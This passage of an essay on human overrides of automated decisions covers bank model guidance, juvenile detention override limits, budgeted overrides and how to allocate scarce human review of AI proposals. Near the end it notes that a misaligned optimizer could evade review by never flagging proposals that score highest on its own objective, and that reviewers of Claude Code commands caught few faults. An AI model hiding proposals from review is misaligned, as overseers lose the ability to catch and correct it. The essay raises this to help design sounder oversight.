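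In guidance from 2011 that covered all kinds of bank models, supervisors advised banks to find out why staff overrode a model and whether the results were better (as published by the FDIC, 2024). They wrote that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

Successful overrides are better evidence against a model than frequent ones, which may come from overconfident staff. Suppose loan officers lend to 200 people who scored below the cut-off, and the model predicts that 40 of them will default. If only 20 do, the officers probably have information that the model lacks. If 40 do, the officers have made loans that the bank meant to avoid. The bank can't run the same check on people the officers refused, because nobody sees whether they would have repaid.

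The agencies withdrew this advice in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text and doesn't mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but it isn't enforceable and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 bulletin. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

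None of these documents gives a numerical limit, but lenders had heard of one. Compliance Action (1999), a trade newsletter, told a reader that the "word on the street" was that examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, though the figure wasn't in the written examination procedures. That limit is little more than a rumour, but the newsletter also gave sensible advice of its own, which was to audit once overrides reached 5% or even less and to look for patterns by branch and by loan officer. A bank's average can hide these patterns. If ten officers have equal workloads, and one overrides 40% of the time while the others never do, the average is only 4%.

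### Limits in juvenile detention

Published limits are easier to find in American juvenile justice. When police bring in a young person, staff often use a form to score the alleged offence, past record and similar factors. The total is meant to reflect the risk that the person will miss court or commit another offence before the case is heard. The score determines whether the recommendation is release, supervision in the community or detention.

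The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), a charity that helps courts reduce detention, published a guide to designing these forms. It warns that the form loses its purpose if staff detain more than 15% of the young people whose scores qualify them for release or supervision. The guide cites no study to support that number.

It does describe a trial in Clark County, Nevada, where staff detained 73 of the 115 young people whose scores were low enough for release, or 64%. The override rate drops to 24% when measured against all 307 young people screened, but that group includes many for whom the rules required or presumed detention.

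*Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) cites a different limit, 10% of all assessments. In Clark County, the 15% limit would have allowed 17 overrides towards detention, while the 10% limit would have allowed 30 overrides in either direction. Some looser guidance for juvenile probation offices recommends only that they re-examine their practices when overrides exceed 5% to 10%. None of these figures comes with evidence that decisions get worse above it.

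Nebraska's officers have exceeded all of these limits for years. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, describes a study of decisions from September 2013 to August 2014 in which officers overrode the form 45% of the time, almost always to detain someone. Of the young people who were released, 93.3% came to their next hearing. But officers had released mainly those with very low scores, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the form worked for anyone else.

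In the newer study, officers overrode 40% of 5,604 recommendations, or 32% by another count in the same report. Most of these overrides were again towards more restriction. Hamilton and his co-authors also tested the form's predictions by calculating how often a young person who went on to miss court had a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Among those released within three days, the figure was 43%. For predicting a new case within six months, it was 47%.

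If the form does no better than guessing, a 10% limit on overrides would force officers to follow bad advice. But the test may understate the form's accuracy. Young people who scored high but were soon released may have had strong points in their favour that the form didn't count, and their good behaviour would make the scores look less accurate.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that overrides made poor predictions slightly worse. Their evidence is that the form predicted better in cases where officers asked for an override (52% for missed court dates) than in cases where they didn't (40%). This evidence is weak because it compares the form's accuracy in two groups of cases and doesn't measure how accurate the officers' own predictions were.

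Some overrides have little to do with the score. The Annie E. Casey Foundation reports that staff often detain low scorers because they can't reach a parent, or because the supervision programme the form recommends doesn't exist yet. A limit on overrides wouldn't solve either problem. A county would do better to try harder to reach parents and to set up the missing programme.

An organisation can calculate a more useful range from its own figures. If about 10% of an optimizer's proposals are faulty, and good reviewers catch between 50% and 90% of faults while rejecting between 1% and 5% of sound proposals, the earlier formula gives an expected override rate of about 6% to 14%. A rate of 1% or 25% would then be a reason to investigate. If 40% of proposals were faulty, the same reviewers should override between about 21% and 39%.

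An override rate outside a range like this should prompt an investigation, but the range shouldn't be a cap on overrides. If 20% of proposals are faulty and staff may override only 10% of all proposals, even a perfect reviewer has to let half of the faulty ones through.

### A fixed budget of overrides

Sometimes people can make only a limited number of overrides, for example because each one uses a hospital bed or a supervisor's time. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how best to use a fixed number of overrides, *K*, over a fixed number of cases, *T*.

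The main example is a caseworker deciding which of two households gets a housing place. The default is to choose the more vulnerable household, but the other might benefit more. The caseworker sees how much an override would gain and must decide at once whether to use one.

The best rule is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later. This value is the difference between the worker's expected gain from the remaining cases with that override still available and without it. On the final case there is nothing to save for, so any gain is worth taking.

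With two cases and one override, the threshold for using the override in the first case is the average gain from using it in the second, counting the gain as zero when an override wouldn't help. In both examples in the table, an override helps in half of all cases, and the average gain over all cases is 5.

| | Even gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when an override helps | 8 or 12, equally likely | 2 (90% of the time) or 82 (10%) |
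| Threshold in the first case | 5 | 5 |
| First-case gains worth taking | 8 and 12 | 82 only |
| Chance of overriding in the first case | 50% | 5% |
| Average total gain from the best rule | 7.5 | 8.85 |
| Average total gain from overriding at the first chance | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When gains are fairly even, the worker should take the first opportunity, because the next one is unlikely to be much better and may never come. When most gains are small and a few are huge, a worker who uses the override on a gain of 2 may have none left when a gain of 82 comes along.

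Workers also have more reason to wait when more cases remain. If the worker with even gains has four cases left and one override, the threshold rises to 8.75, so a gain of 8 is no longer enough and the worker should wait for 12. In the paper's simulations with 20 cases and five overrides, workers with fairly even gains used their overrides at a nearly constant rate, while those with rare large gains saved most of theirs until near the end.

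Pokharel and his co-authors prove that how often the best worker overrides does not depend on the size of the gains. If every gain in the table were ten times as large, the threshold would rise from 5 to 50 and the worker would make the same choices. Two offices could therefore have the same override rate even though one gained ten times as much from its overrides.

In the model, the worker knows exactly how much each override will gain, so no override does harm. A limit on overrides can therefore only reduce the total benefit. The model shows how to use overrides under a limit, but it doesn't justify imposing one. With reviewers like the worse bail judges, a limit might help by preventing some bad overrides, but it could just as easily prevent good ones.

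### Evidence from homelessness services

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

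These "overrides" are departures from the caseworkers' own usual practice. Some may be ordinary decisions that the tree was too simple to predict, although the main results changed little with simpler or more complicated trees.

Caseworkers seem to have responded to how much housing was available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite change, from a shelter to transitional housing, were about 10% higher, but this increase could be due to chance.

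This fits the model, in which people need less reason to override when overrides are more plentiful. The researchers acknowledge that it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers offer housing when they have it.

The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in most other months. Workers might override more at the start of a week or year if they limit their overrides for that period and expect each one to help by roughly the same amount. But Monday's cases could also be different, because some households wait over the weekend and may arrive in a worse state.

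The records don't show that caseworkers had a limited number of overrides, or how much any household gained from one. They can't show whether the overrides were good decisions or well timed.

### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also save effort by reviewing fewer proposals over time. For example, a clinic using an AI to prescribe acne treatments could plan in advance for a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

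If the physician overrides none of the first 100 prescriptions, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true override rate is below about 3%. This is because the chance of seeing no overrides is (1 − *o*)¹⁰⁰, where *o* is the true rate, and that chance falls to 5% when *o* is about 3%. For other numbers of cases with no overrides, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

The fault rate could be higher because the physician may miss some faults. If she catches half of them, the fault rate could be up to twice the override rate, or about 6%. The last column below uses the 13.6% catch rate of the testers who reviewed commands in Claude Code. A physician reading prescriptions would probably do better, but nobody knows by how much without testing her.

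| Cases with no overrides | Highest likely override rate | Highest likely fault rate if the reviewer catches half | Highest likely fault rate if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A mediocre system is also quite likely to have a clean record. If 3% of prescriptions were faulty and the physician caught half, she would have a 22% chance of finding nothing wrong in 100 cases. If she overrode three of the 100 rather than none, the highest likely override rate would rise from 3% to 7.6%. The decision to loosen review should therefore depend on both what the reviewer found and how many patients the AI has treated.

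The number of clean cases needed depends on how much harm a fault does. Using the earlier symbols, a reviewer who never rejects a sound proposal is worth paying for if the override rate is above *c*/(*L* − *k*). To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than this, an organisation needs a run without overrides of about:

3(*L* − *k*) / *c* cases

With *c* = 1 and *k* = 5, this comes to 135 cases if a fault costs 50 and about 1,500 if it costs 500. One hundred cases may be enough for a cream that a patient can stop using, but far too few for a drug that could cause lasting damage.

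The catch rate doesn't appear in this formula because an inattentive reviewer provides weaker evidence but also prevents less harm, and the two effects cancel. A long run without overrides can therefore justify dropping a reviewer who never notices anything, even if the optimizer is dangerous. The organisation should first plant some faults to see whether she catches them or whether it needs a better reviewer.

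All these calculations assume that later cases resemble the first ones. The first 100 patients might have unusually simple acne, or the company might update its software after the 500th. Weekly samples help to detect such changes, and larger samples detect them sooner. Suppose the fault rate jumps to 5% and the physician catches half the faults in the prescriptions she checks. She would catch the first one after about two weeks on average if she checked 20 prescriptions a week, and after about eight weeks if she checked five.

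### Where to spend scarce review

When people can't review every proposal, they have to choose which to check. They can check those that could do the most harm, as hospitals do when they interrupt doctors only for the most dangerous drug combinations. Whether people can undo an action matters as much as its size, because they must check an irreversible action before it happens but can check a reversible one afterwards. Asking a programmer to approve an agent's plan instead of each command also directs attention to larger decisions, if the programmer reads the plan.

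The optimizer can also hand decisions to a person when its confidence is low, as robots trained with ThriftyDAgger did. The simplest version uses a fixed threshold. For example, a system might pass on every case where its confidence is below 90%. This wastes effort if the person finds the same cases hard.

Learning to defer is a more sophisticated method that also accounts for the person's abilities. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the person's decisions and the correct answers, so that it learns to hand over a case only when the person is likely to do better. If the system is 60% likely to be right and the person 55%, the system should keep the case, despite its uncertainty. If the system is 90% likely to be right and the person 97%, it should hand the case over, provided the extra accuracy is worth the person's time.

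This method can't help with mistakes that the system doesn't predict, as when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures. A misaligned optimizer could also avoid review by never flagging the proposals that rank highest on its own objective. The training data become outdated if people get better or worse at the task, or tire because they now see only the hard cases.

A third option is to predict where an override would help most, as in the advance ranking of price overrides at Zalando. For each proposal, the expected harm a review prevents is the chance of a fault, times the chance the reviewer catches it, times the harm the fault would cause. The table gives an example with 100 proposals of each kind and only enough time to review 100 in total. For simplicity, reviewers never reject a sound proposal.

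| Kind of proposal | Fault rate | Catch rate | Cost of a fault | Harm prevented by reviewing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer is least sure | 30% | 60% | 10 | 180 |
| Most is at stake | 1% | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reviewer has useful extra information | 10% | 80% | 100 | 800 |

Choosing which proposals to review by uncertainty alone or by stakes alone would miss those where review does the most good. But predicting the value of an override requires good estimates of all three factors, and estimates for rare, serious faults are usually poor. If the fault rate in the middle row were really 5%, reviewing those proposals would prevent harm worth 1,000, more than any other choice. Requiring review is therefore safer when a mistake would be disastrous or permanent, regardless of the estimates.

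Whichever method an organisation uses, it should set aside part of its reviewers' time for proposals chosen at random. If reviewers see only the cases the software selects, the organisation can't tell how many faults the selection misses.
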